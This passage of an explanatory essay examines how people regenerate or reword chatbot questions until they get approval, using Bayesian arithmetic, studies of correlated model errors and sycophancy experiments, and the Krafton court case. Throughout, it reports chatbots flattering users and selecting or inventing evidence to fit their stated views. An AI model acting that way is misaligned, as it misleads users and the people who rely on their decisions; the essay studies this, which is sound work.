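The company head can also change the answer by changing the alternatives. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, gave models 1,079 moral dilemmas, each with six possible actions reflecting different moral concerns, such as care, fairness or sanctity. The models sometimes judged one action alone and sometimes chose among two, three or all six. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action when it had alternatives, but agreed with it comparatively often when it saw that action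 on its own. Llama 3 70B often chose actions based on authority from a longer list but rejected them when it judged them alone.

Jotautaitė and colleagues call this inconsistency, but it need not be a contradiction. A person can find a restaurant acceptable and still never choose it over five others, or choose the least bad of six she would rather avoid. The models are also old, and newer ones may be more consistent. The finding still matters for anyone who reports a chatbot's approval. If the company head asks only whether full automation would be acceptable, the chatbot might approve it, even though it would have recommended a trial in one department if she had listed both options. The board would need to know which question she asked.

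### New facts and mere preferences

A true and relevant fact, such as the manager's check on large purchases, can rightly change the chatbot's answer. If the company head adds only that she is excited about the plan, she has given the chatbot no new information about the plan itself.

Some preferences are relevant facts, however. If she would accept a few more bad hires to fill jobs faster, a good advisor needs to know that, just as a financial advisor needs to know how much risk a household can tolerate. Those preferences concern what she wants the plan to achieve, whereas a wish for the chatbot to approve the plan has no bearing on whether it would achieve those goals.

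Her belief that the plan is good is a harder case, because an experienced executive's opinion is some evidence. Suppose that good and bad plans are equally common and that she is right about 70 per cent of them, so a plan she supports is 70 per cent likely to be good. From his own independent evidence, the advisor would put the chance at 40 per cent. If he combines the two by Bayes' rule, he gets 61 per cent and recommends the plan. His reasoning is sound, but she may take his yes as a separate opinion and become more than 70 per cent confident, when his evidence should have brought her down to 61. She would then be counting her own opinion twice. She would have learned more if she had asked for his view without revealing hers, then combined the two.

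*SyPS* (2026) proposes a test for the influence of preferences alone. It puts each situation to a model in eight wordings, including a neutral one, a confident one, one that seeks validation and one that asks for an independent judgement. The facts stay the same, so if the model sides with the user more under some wordings, the social cues are probably responsible. The company head could try a smaller version by telling the chatbot in several chats that she supports the plan and in several others that she opposes it. If the verdict matched whichever view she had stated, she could learn nothing about the plan from the chatbot's agreement.

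Some additions look like facts but mostly add pressure to agree. "Our consultants recommend it" may be true, and it deserves some weight if the consultants studied the plan. In the T-shirt experiment, the suggestions came with a source and a price but no reasons, and Claude wrote the reasons itself.

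## What is a yes worth after several tries?

The company head got her yes on the third try. How much that yes should reassure her board depends on how many times she was willing to try, and the board can't tell that from the answer.

If each try brings a yes with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one yes is therefore

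1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a chatbot approves a plan one time in ten, seven tries give a 52 per cent chance of at least one yes, and 22 tries raise it to 90 per cent. At half a minute each, 22 tries take 11 minutes.

Almost any plan can get a yes if someone keeps asking, so a yes is informative only if good plans get one more easily than bad plans do. Suppose that half of all plans like the company head's are good, and that each time someone asks, the chatbot approves 70 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones. If 100 people with such plans each ask once, 35 good plans and 15 bad ones get a yes, so an approved plan is 70 per cent likely to be good. If they each ask up to five times until they get a yes, nearly all 50 good plans are approved, but so are about 42 of the 50 bad ones. An approved plan is then only about 55 per cent likely to be good, compared with 50 per cent before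 anyone asked.

Someone who knows the whole sequence of answers can judge the plan more accurately. The probability of getting four noes and then a yes is 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or about 0.6 per cent, for a good plan and 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or about 7.2 per cent, for a bad one. The sequence is almost 13 times as likely with a bad plan, so the plan is only about 7 per cent likely to be good.

| What someone knows about the answers | Chance that the plan is good |
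|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| One planned question, answered yes | 70% |
| At least one yes in three tries | 60% |
| At least one yes in five tries | 55% |
| Two noes, then a yes | 30% |
| Four noes, then a yes | 7% |

With these made-up rates, each yes multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 7/3 and each no divides them by 7/3, so a yes and a no cancel out. After two noes and a yes, the company head should therefore put the chance that the plan is good at 30 per cent, the same as after a single no. If her board thinks she planned to ask only once and got a yes, it will put the chance at 70 per cent.

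### Asking again does no harm if every answer counts

A principal who remembers all five answers and gives each its proper weight knows more than one who asked once. Her reason for stopping doesn't change the strength of the evidence. Four noes and a yes are 13 times as likely from a bad plan as from a good one, whether she set out to ask five times or to stop at the first yes.

Choosing when to stop doesn't mislead her if she weighs all the answers correctly. Suppose she keeps asking until she is 80 per cent sure that her plan is good, and drops the plan if she never gets there. Then 80 per cent of the plans she approves will be good. Only 50 plans in 100 are good, so she can approve at most 62 or 63, of which at most 12 or 13 are bad. She will therefore approve no more than a quarter of the bad plans, however many times she asks. If she instead ignores the noes and stops at the first yes,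 she will approve 83 per cent of the bad plans within five tries.

Chen and Heese use the same principle in their model of the Bonn experiment with coloured balls. If someone updates correctly, their average belief when they stop must equal their belief at the start. The subjects started with a 35 per cent chance that the paying option was harmless, so no stopping rule could be expected to bring more than half of them to 70 per cent.

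This protection works only if the company head knows how often the chatbot approves good plans and how often it approves bad ones, and she probably doesn't. If she thinks it is much better at telling them apart than it is, she will give too much weight to every answer, including the noes.

### When the model repeats its own mistake

The formula for *n* tries assumes that every bad plan has the same chance of approval on every try. In practice, a chatbot may reject some bad plans every time and approve others on some tries but not others. Suppose it never approves half of the bad plans and approves the other half 60 per cent of the time. The average chance of approval on the first try is still 30 per cent. But five tries now produce at least one yes for only 49 per cent of bad plans instead of 83 per cent, and no number of tries can raise that above 50 per cent.

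Because of this consistency, repeated tries mislead the board less. If good plans still win approval 70 per cent of the time on each try, a plan that gets a yes within five tries is 67 per cent likely to be good, almost as likely as one that gets a yes to a single planned question. The noes also count less against the plan. After four noes and a yes, it is about 42 per cent likely to be good, compared with 7 per cent when the tries were independent, because the yes shows that the plan isn't one the chatbot always rejects.

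Consistency also limits what an honest principal can learn by asking again. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this limit with 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and a random part that varies between answers. Averaging many answers removes the random part but not the shared part.

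The shared part turned out to be most of the error. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. When *N* answers have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the answers had been independent and free of shared error, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent. Raising the temperature made almost no difference. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread among the answers fell by 93 per cent, but the shared error barely changed. The copies came to agree without becoming more accurate.

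These were small models answering numerical questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to advice from a large chatbot. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found something similar in a small test of larger models reading legal documents. Taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point for each of four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

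If the company head regenerates the answer thirty times and counts the results, she will learn quite accurately how often this model approves this plan. But thirty yeses could all come from the same error about how such systems work, and generating more answers won't correct it.

Different models also share errors, as the forecasting questions showed. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, thirty answers from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes when they judged, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models are worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. In its example of how shared errors can mislead a statistician, a test that treated 1,000 votes as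 independent gave a score of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for a significant result. A test that allowed for shared errors gave 1.52 on the same votes, well below the threshold.

Different models can also rely on the same sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three AI systems using the same document collection or tool may provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest. If three chatbots search the web for the company head's vendor and all find the same press release, her three answers all rest on the vendor's own account.

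### What a board should make of a single yes

The company head read the two noes, but if she treats them as failed attempts that the third answer has replaced, she will be 70 per cent confident when she should be 30 per cent confident. She can correct this by scrolling back up. Her board never saw the noes, but it can still ask what someone in her position would have done to get a yes.

In *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014), Felgenhauer and Schulte worked out what a rational board would conclude. One of their examples is a girl who wants to go to a party and tells her parents that two of her friends are allowed to go. The parents should wonder how many other friends she asked. In their model, an agent wants approval whether or not her plan is good, and a decision maker wants to approve only good plans. The agent can run as many tests as she likes, one after another, and reveal only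 the favourable results, but she can't fake any. The decision maker knows all this but can't see how many tests she ran.

If tests cost nothing, no number of favourable results can persuade the decision maker, because the agent would keep testing until she had as many as he required, whether her plan was good or bad.

Favourable results regain some value when tests cost something, because agents sometimes give up, and they do so more often when the plan is bad. In one of Felgenhauer and Schulte's examples, half of all plans are good, each test is right seven times in eight, and approval is worth six times the cost of a test. After one unfavourable result, the next test has a 22 per cent chance of being favourable. This is above the one in six needed to justify its cost, so the agent tries again. After two unfavourable results the chance falls to 14 per cent, and she gives up. A decision maker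 who sees one favourable result should therefore be 81 per cent confident in the plan. If he knew that she had run only one test, he could be 87.5 per cent confident.

He can do better by requiring two favourable results. The agent then needs more successes to persuade him, so it is no longer worth her while to continue if the first test is unfavourable. Two favourable results then justify 95 per cent confidence.

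An agent keeps testing for longer when the stakes are higher or the tests are cheaper, so the same evidence becomes less persuasive and the decision maker has to demand more of it. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that this is why a small group of environmentalists can be more convincing than a big firm with identical evidence. If the decision maker can consider only a few results, high enough stakes make persuasion impossible.

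With a chatbot, the board would have to require an absurdly large number of favourable answers. Suppose approval is worth $5,000 to the company head and each try takes 83 cents' worth of her time, as in the earlier example, so approval is worth about 6,000 tries. If her chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time, Felgenhauer and Schulte's formula implies that if the board asked for fewer than about 1,800 favourable answers, she would keep trying until she had them, so the board would learn nothing from seeing them.

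This conclusion depends on the tests being independent, and regenerated answers aren't. In the earlier example, where the chatbot never approves half of the bad plans, a plan that gets a yes is still 67 per cent likely to be good, even after unlimited tries. So if a chatbot always rejects the worst plans, its yes keeps some value however many times the company head regenerates the answer. But she can often get round the rejection by rewording the question or changing models, which makes the yes worth less.

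Some economists have found that hidden testing can leave the decision maker better off. In Felgenhauer and Loerke's *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (2017), an agent designs each test and decides how many to run. She persuades the decision maker less often when she tests in private than in public, but he gets better information. Herresthal, in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, found that if a biased advisor's preferences differ enough from the decision maker's, the decision maker does at least as well under private testing as under public testing. One reason is that an advisor may run fewer tests if everyone can see the results.

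These results depend on a decision maker who assumes he is seeing a selection and demands more evidence to compensate. A board that takes the company head's yes at face value gets no such benefit. Perhaps boards will learn to be as suspicious of chatbot answers as many readers already are of testimonials on a company's website.

### Stopping when the news is good

Stopping when you like the answer increases the danger, and people in the Bonn experiment tended to do this. At any given point, subjects with money at stake were 25 per cent less likely to stop than the comparison group after mostly bad news, and 15 per cent more likely after mostly good news. The difference between these two effects is unlikely to be due to chance.

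The extra draws after bad news seem to have spared some of the other participants from harm. Subjects with a stake harmed them in 32 per cent of cases and the comparison group did so in 27 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and Heese estimate that subjects with a stake would have harmed them in 38 per cent of cases if they had searched as the comparison group did.

Some subjects saw the running total on the screen but didn't act on it. Of the 224 subjects with a stake who drew at least one ball, 37 took the money even though most of their balls had counted against doing so. A company head could likewise see four noes among five answers and still go ahead.

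Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, found a similar pattern in a game where people weighed the evidence themselves. The 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass by on a conveyor belt for as long as they liked, then judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each factory mostly made one product but sometimes made the other. Participants gained points for correct judgements and lost points for wrong ones. They had also "invested" in one type of factory, which gained them points if they were in that type and lost them points if they were in the other. Because their answers didn't affect the points from this investment, wishful thinking could only lose them points.

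Participants watched fewer items before concluding that they were in the factory they hoped for, and needed a smaller share of the items to support that conclusion. They mistook an unwelcome factory for a welcome one 31 per cent of the time, and made the opposite mistake 25 per cent of the time. A second study, with 92 people, showed the same pattern.

Gesiarz and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model of how the evidence built up, and found two biases. Participants started out leaning slightly towards the welcome answer, which further evidence could correct. Evidence also built up faster when the factory was the welcome kind, which the researchers interpret as participants giving welcome evidence more weight. Watching for longer would not correct this second bias and could make it worse.

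Unequal weights remove the protection that comes from counting every answer. Suppose the company head remembers both noes and can honestly say she considered every answer, but she gives each no half the weight of a yes. Her two noes and one yes then cancel out, leaving her at 50 per cent instead of 30. Four noes and a yes would leave her at 30 per cent instead of 7.

A pleasant answer alone doesn't seem to produce this bias. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments with over 1,500 participants on topics such as cancer survival rates and infant mortality. People did not trust good news more than bad news when neither had any bearing on their self-image or decisions. A board member with no attachment to the plan may therefore weigh the same five answers more evenly than the company head, if she shows them to him.

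### When the chatbot does the selecting

A user can keep every answer, weigh them all equally and still end up with a biased sample, because a sycophantic chatbot may have chosen evidence that agrees with her. Suppose she mentions that she expects automation to save money, and the chatbot replies with three true stories of companies that saved money. Such stories would exist even if most companies that automated had lost money. If she takes them as typical, she will become more confident for no good reason.

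Batista and Griffiths (2026) model this mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user forms a hypothesis from some evidence and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with examples drawn from the world as it is, which would lead the user to the truth over many rounds. The sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true. The user updates by Bayes' rule as though these examples were a fair sample, and so becomes steadily more confident in the original hypothesis.

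The average belief across many such users doesn't change. If 40 users in 100 start with the right hypothesis, about 40 will still hold it at the end, but nearly everyone will be more certain. The average belief of someone who updates correctly in the ball-drawing experiment also stays the same, but individual beliefs there tend to move towards the truth, while here they move towards whatever the user said first.

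Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants told OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model their current guess and how sure they were of it, and the model gave them another sequence that followed the rule. The researchers varied how the model chose these sequences.

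| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the model had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about the sequences, and 11.8 per cent of these participants found the rule.

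The model with no special instructions had much the same effect as the one instructed to give sequences that fitted people's guesses. In both groups, participants rarely found the rule but became more confident. Participants given random sequences found the rule far more often, because a sequence such as 20-4-12 immediately rules out "increases by 2". Their confidence also fell sharply, which was mostly a good thing, since most first guesses were wrong.

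Sequences chosen to contradict a guess were less successful than the theory might suggest, possibly because they still followed some narrower pattern. They did better than sequences chosen to fit the guess (14.1 against 8.4 per cent), but the difference could be due to chance. The paper's example for someone who guesses "increases by 2" is 2-8-14, which could lead them to guess "increases by the same amount each time" instead. If that is right, the company head may learn less from asking the chatbot to argue against her than from asking it for an unselected list of companies that tried the same thing.

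The design also favoured the result. The true rule was broader than most people's guesses, so a sequence that fitted such a guess could never expose the mistake. If the guess had been broader than the rule, testing it with examples could have revealed the error quickly. More people also dropped out of the random group than out of the others. About 16 per cent of the random group gave no final confidence rating, against 2 per cent of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. This may have made the random group look somewhat better than it was, but it would be hard for dropout to explain a fivefold difference in how often people discovered the rule. Participants also had little reason to care about the rule.

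The theory assumes that users mistake a tailored sample for a fair one. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users know the sample is tailored. They wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots, but they used only simulated users.

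Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In every round, the user states an opinion in line with her current beliefs, and the chatbot has two pieces of evidence it could mention, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one tells her whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim.

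A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds by 1.5 with each supporting message, so she becomes 99 per cent sure of a false claim once she has heard 12 more messages for it than against it. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened to half of the users when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, because their first stated opinion was as likely to be false as true and the chatbot then reinforced it. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten did measurable harm. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since it could still choose which facts to mention.

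These users update their beliefs as ideal Bayesians would, but they don't know that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and this causes most of their errors. Chandra and colleagues also simulated informed users, who know that it may be and estimate how often from its behaviour. Informed users were misled far less often. They recognised a very sycophantic chatbot and stopped learning from it. A moderately sycophantic one still misled them more often than an impartial chatbot would have, and it misled them most when it stated only true facts, probably because its bias was then harder to detect.

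The argument that limited the company head to approving a quarter of bad plans also limits how often an informed user can become sure of a falsehood, as long as she understands how the chatbot chooses its replies. Of such users who become 99 per cent sure of something, 99 in 100 have to be right. If she starts from even odds, she can therefore become that sure of a falsehood at most about 1 per cent of the time, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The paper's title is accurate, but the figure of one half comes from users who trusted the chatbot completely. Chandra and colleagues reply, correctly, that even a slight increase in risk could harm many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

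A board that reads one yes and assumes the company head asked once is like the trusting user. Telling board members that chatbots flatter people would help, but they would also need to know that she could have asked several times, because unlike the informed users in the simulation, they don't see every message. The simulated users had no one else to consult, but the company head could call three companies that already use the vendor's system, ideally ones the vendor didn't choose. What they tell her won't depend on how many times she asked her chatbot.

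## Do people shop for agreement among AI answers, and does it change their decisions?

It isn't clear how often people do what the company head did. To find out, a researcher would have to know the first answer, whether the person asked again, and which answer they relied on in the end. The closest studies measure things like how many chatbots people use, whether they check an answer before acting on it, and how one conversation affects a decision, but none isolates the search for agreement.

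A company that runs a chatbot could supply part of the missing evidence by using its logs to compare how often users regenerate an answer after a yes and after a no. But the logs wouldn't show whether a user had asked a rival's chatbot the same question, or which answer she pasted into a proposal. A difference would also be hard to interpret, because disappointing answers may be worse in quality. If the chatbot said no because it had misread the company head's question, she would have a good reason to try again.

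An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly giving people either a well-argued yes or an equally well-argued no. The researchers would then count how many people asked again and note which answers those people showed to someone else. Similarly, in the Bonn experiment with coloured balls, chance decided whether a subject's first draw was good or bad news.

### Several chatbots, mostly for checking

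Using more than one chatbot is common, at least among enthusiasts. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people in late 2025, mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4 per cent had used two or more chatbots in the previous six months, and 52.9 per cent three or more. About four in five respondents used AI chat daily or almost daily, so the figures for the general public are probably lower.

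The survey recorded which chatbots people had used, but not whether they had put the same question to more than one. Someone who writes code with Claude and plans holidays with Gemini counts as using two, while the company head would count as using one even if she had regenerated her answer twenty times. Most of the people who had used more than one chatbot could easily ask another after getting an unwelcome answer, but the survey doesn't show how many do.

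Their reasons for choosing a chatbot are slightly more relevant. Grok, xAI's chatbot, attracted users for its content policy, while Claude attracted them for the quality of its answers. People who pick a chatbot because it discusses topics that others refuse are choosing an advisor by what it will say. But a chatbot that answers more questions doesn't necessarily agree with its users more often, and only 35 people in the sample used Grok.

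*One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use several AI models. Ten people in their twenties who regularly used at least two models kept a diary of their AI use for four days and then gave interviews. Four checked answers with another model when they needed to be sure of the facts. One would paste ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, ask for supporting evidence, then take the evidence back to ChatGPT and ask whether it was correct. Another liked to tell ChatGPT what Claude had answered and ask for its view, hoping to start a debate.

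Three participants behaved more like the company head, at least on the surface. When an answer disappointed them, they sometimes blamed their own instructions and kept revising them until the same model gave them what they needed. One compared people who complain after a lazy prompt to a bad driver who blames the car. Revising prompts this way works well for software, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. It works much less well for a question such as whether to hand over a company's hiring, where the only test may be whether the person likes the answer. If the company head did the same with her plan, she would blame every negative answer on how she had worded the question.

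Four diary participants sometimes stayed with a familiar chatbot because they didn't want to explain themselves to a new one. One of them, a wildlife photographer, trusted Gemini partly because it identified birds the way he would, by first looking at features such as the beak. He knows a lot about birds, so a shared method is a reasonable sign of quality. A chatbot that reasoned about automation the way the company head does would feel just as trustworthy to her, though she has much less experience with automation than he has with birds.

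In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 accounts by Reddit users who had used AI for their own legal problems, such as debts, divorces and disputes with landlords. Only 15 described comparing several models. About 17 per cent mentioned any independent check, whether with another model, a professional or an authoritative legal source, and about 20 per cent asked other Reddit users for feedback while it could still affect what they did. Most mentioned neither, though some may have checked without saying so. People with a success to report may also be more likely to post, so the accounts are a rough guide to what users in general do.

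The danger for most of these users was probably that they would accept the first answer, not that they would keep asking for a better one. More than three quarters of the accounts involved drafting documents, such as a letter to a landlord. These requests resemble the company head's how-to question, because a chatbot can write a convincing letter for a weak case without judging the case. Several users reported that a letter in a lawyer's style made the other side take them seriously for the first time, but that would have been little evidence that they were in the right.

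Owens and colleagues found that people who asked Reddit for feedback on a chatbot's advice got very different reactions depending on the forum. In forums about AI tools, supportive comments outnumbered sceptical ones by about 1.4 to 1, while in legal forums there were 26 sceptical comments and only 4 supportive ones. Someone who wanted approval would be more likely to get it in a forum about AI tools, but they don't show that anyone chose a forum for that reason.

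People say they ask several models mostly to check answers. They may not notice or admit other motives, as Leung and Urminsky's study of search terms suggested. Even honest checking can have the same effect as shopping for agreement if people check only the answers they don't like.

### The chief executive who asked ChatGPT

After a three-day trial in Delaware, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) gave an unusually detailed account of an executive who turned to a chatbot after a colleague had warned him (*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*).

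Krafton, a South Korean video game company, bought a studio called Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left control with the studio's two founders and the manager who ran its business, and Krafton could dismiss the three only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty. In May 2025, as the studio prepared to release the game *Subnautica 2*, Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful release would trigger a payout of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had overpaid for the studio and feared the payout would make him look like a "pushover".

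Kim began to consider dismissing the three men. On 2 June, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that the company would probably still owe the payout if it dismissed them, and might also face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the payout would be difficult to cancel. He passed this on to Park and complained that the contract left Krafton unable to do anything.

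A colleague and a chatbot had by then given him much the same answer, but he kept pursuing the idea. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he formed a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the payout or take over the studio. He then asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed. It advised Krafton to present the dispute to fans as a matter of quality and trust, secure control of the publishing rights and the game's code, and prepare materials for its legal defence. It also suggested combining hard and soft pressure so that moderates inside the studio would push for a compromise.

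Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's website without involving the studio. It locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the online shop where the studio planned to sell the game, and sent the founders a legal letter. On 1 July it dismissed all three men. In March 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had breached the contract, gave the manager his job back and extended the period in which the studio could earn the payout. She left damages for a later phase of the case.

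Kim came closest to shopping for agreement when he changed his question. ChatGPT could answer no when he asked about cancelling the payout, but when he asked what to do if there was no deal, it could help without judging whether a takeover was lawful or wise. The judgment quotes only part of the strategy, so ChatGPT may also have given warnings. The quoted part doesn't recommend dismissing anyone, and it advises Krafton to consult outside experts.

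In other respects the case doesn't fit the pattern of shopping for agreement. Asking a second source about a legal question is sensible, and the judgment doesn't describe ChatGPT telling Kim that he could cancel the payout after all. It also doesn't describe him using the strategy to persuade anyone that an independent advisor had approved his plan, as the company head did with her board. He seems to have got what he wanted by moving from asking whether he could cancel the payout to asking how.

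Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the payout, so nobody can say how many times he asked. The only record of ChatGPT's answer is a message in which he complained about it to Park: "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn ..." The words "now" and "starts to" could mean that earlier answers had been more encouraging, or could just be loose phrasing.

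It is also uncertain how much ChatGPT changed what Krafton did. Kim was considering dismissals before he consulted it. On 27 June, after negotiations had stalled, Krafton's head of strategy suggested to him that a takeover might be easier, and he replied, "Set a date." Krafton's actions closely matched ChatGPT's strategy, which suggests that ChatGPT influenced how Krafton pursued the takeover. The match is much weaker evidence that Krafton would otherwise have left the studio alone. The plan also did not involve letting an AI system make decisions.

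A case like this also becomes public because it goes wrong. If a chatbot advises an executive against a reckless plan and the executive drops it, there is no court ruling to study. To learn how AI advice usually affects decisions, researchers have to compare people who get it with people who don't.

### A flattering chatbot that moderated people's choices

The largest comparison of this kind, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), is more encouraging than the Krafton case. The participants were about 1,500 American adults, who each made 10 of 30 decisions that economists and other social scientists often study. They decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund, or how much tax an imaginary person owed. Most of the decisions affected what participants or other people earned.

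Participants first said which way they were leaning. The software then randomly assigned them to decide straight away or to chat with an AI first. Some chats used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one with an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chat lasted no more than four minutes and opened with an editable message stating the participant's leaning. Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in about half of the chats and GPT-5.2 in the rest.

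Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that could favour one choice or the other and used another model to record which ones came up in each conversation. They checked a sample of these ratings against those of human assistants. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the choice the participant was leaning towards. In all 30 tasks, it also agreed with participants more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them.

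If participants had taken this at face value, those who already wanted to send the stranger a lot should have sent more, and those who wanted to send little should have sent less. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this divergence as the gap between the two groups' average choices, in standard deviations.

| Before deciding | Points that supported the person's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
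| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Each group moved about 0.1 standard deviations towards the other, so the change in a typical person's choice was small, but the gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. It widened reasonably clearly in only one task, which was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the overall result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push the groups further apart.

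With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost the same as with no chat. Sycophancy therefore removed nearly all of the moderating effect, but it didn't leave people more extreme than if they had decided alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the chatbot telling people things they hadn't considered. Suppose the company head is leaning towards full automation and the chatbot gives her five reasons in favour and three against, which is close to the ordinary chatbot's average. She has probably already thought of most of the reasons in favour, but the three against may be new to her, so they can move her more.

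Other results support this. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Extra time to think doesn't explain the narrowing, which was weaker in tasks where the chatbot's points were more one-sided and no stronger in tasks where people took longer.

But a narrower gap isn't always an improvement. Two people who differ in how much they care about strangers should send different amounts, and a chatbot that persuades both to send the same amount hasn't improved their decisions. For such decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann rely on participants' certainty that they had made the right choice, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations. This shows that people found the advice useful, but certainty can also rise for bad reasons, as it did when Batista and Griffiths' participants tested number rules with a chatbot. The more sycophantic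 chatbot raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did, but seemed to improve their accuracy less.

### Would other chatbots be worse?

To check whether the ordinary chatbot was less sycophantic than most, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. About two thirds of those models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the added instruction. Sycophancy had risen at most slightly since 2024, and that rise could be due to chance.

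The comparison covers only a model's first reply, and the 54 models ran with the experimenters' instructions instead of the ones companies use in their products. A long conversation, or a chatbot that remembers months of a user's opinions, could be more one-sided.

All 54 models listed more points for the user's leaning than against it. Switching to another company's chatbot is therefore unlikely to remove the bias if the company head's question reveals that she wants to automate. A chatbot could still advise her against automating, even after listing more advantages than drawbacks.

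Companies might still make their chatbots more flattering if customers wanted it, but participants showed no desire for more flattery than they were already getting. After each chat, they said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, knowing that a few of them would get their choice. About 65 per cent wanted the same one. The extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, and participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less useful and enjoyable. The experiment had no blunt or critical chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have liked less flattery.

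People were also keener to chat with AI about tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less keen when a task raised moral questions, so they didn't seem to want AI advice most where it would do the most harm. Participants who used AI at least once a week moderated their choices more than the others did. One would expect the opposite if heavy users were especially easy to flatter.

### Why other experiments look more worrying

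Two other papers draw gloomier conclusions: *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, and *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann describe both, and the results conflict less than the titles suggest.

Cheng and colleagues asked people about a past conflict with someone. Those who had talked to a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic were less willing to repair the relationship than those who had talked to one instructed to be the opposite. This shows that sycophancy can matter, but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. The critical chatbot may have made people more willing to apologise, while the sycophantic one had no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that people stayed closer to their original leaning with the more sycophantic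 of two chatbots.

Rathje and colleagues studied opinions on four divisive political issues. Standard models had no effect on how people's attitudes shifted, though models instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes had one. This is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's study, in which an extra instruction clearly changed how people decided.

The subject probably matters too. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks was dividing a training budget between two horses, which doesn't touch on how people see themselves the way a political opinion or an argument with a friend does. The researchers accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or pride is involved. The company head has money at stake, as many of their participants did, but she has also spent months on her plan and her reputation depends on it. Her pride may make her views harder to moderate than those of someone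 who read about a problem two minutes ago.

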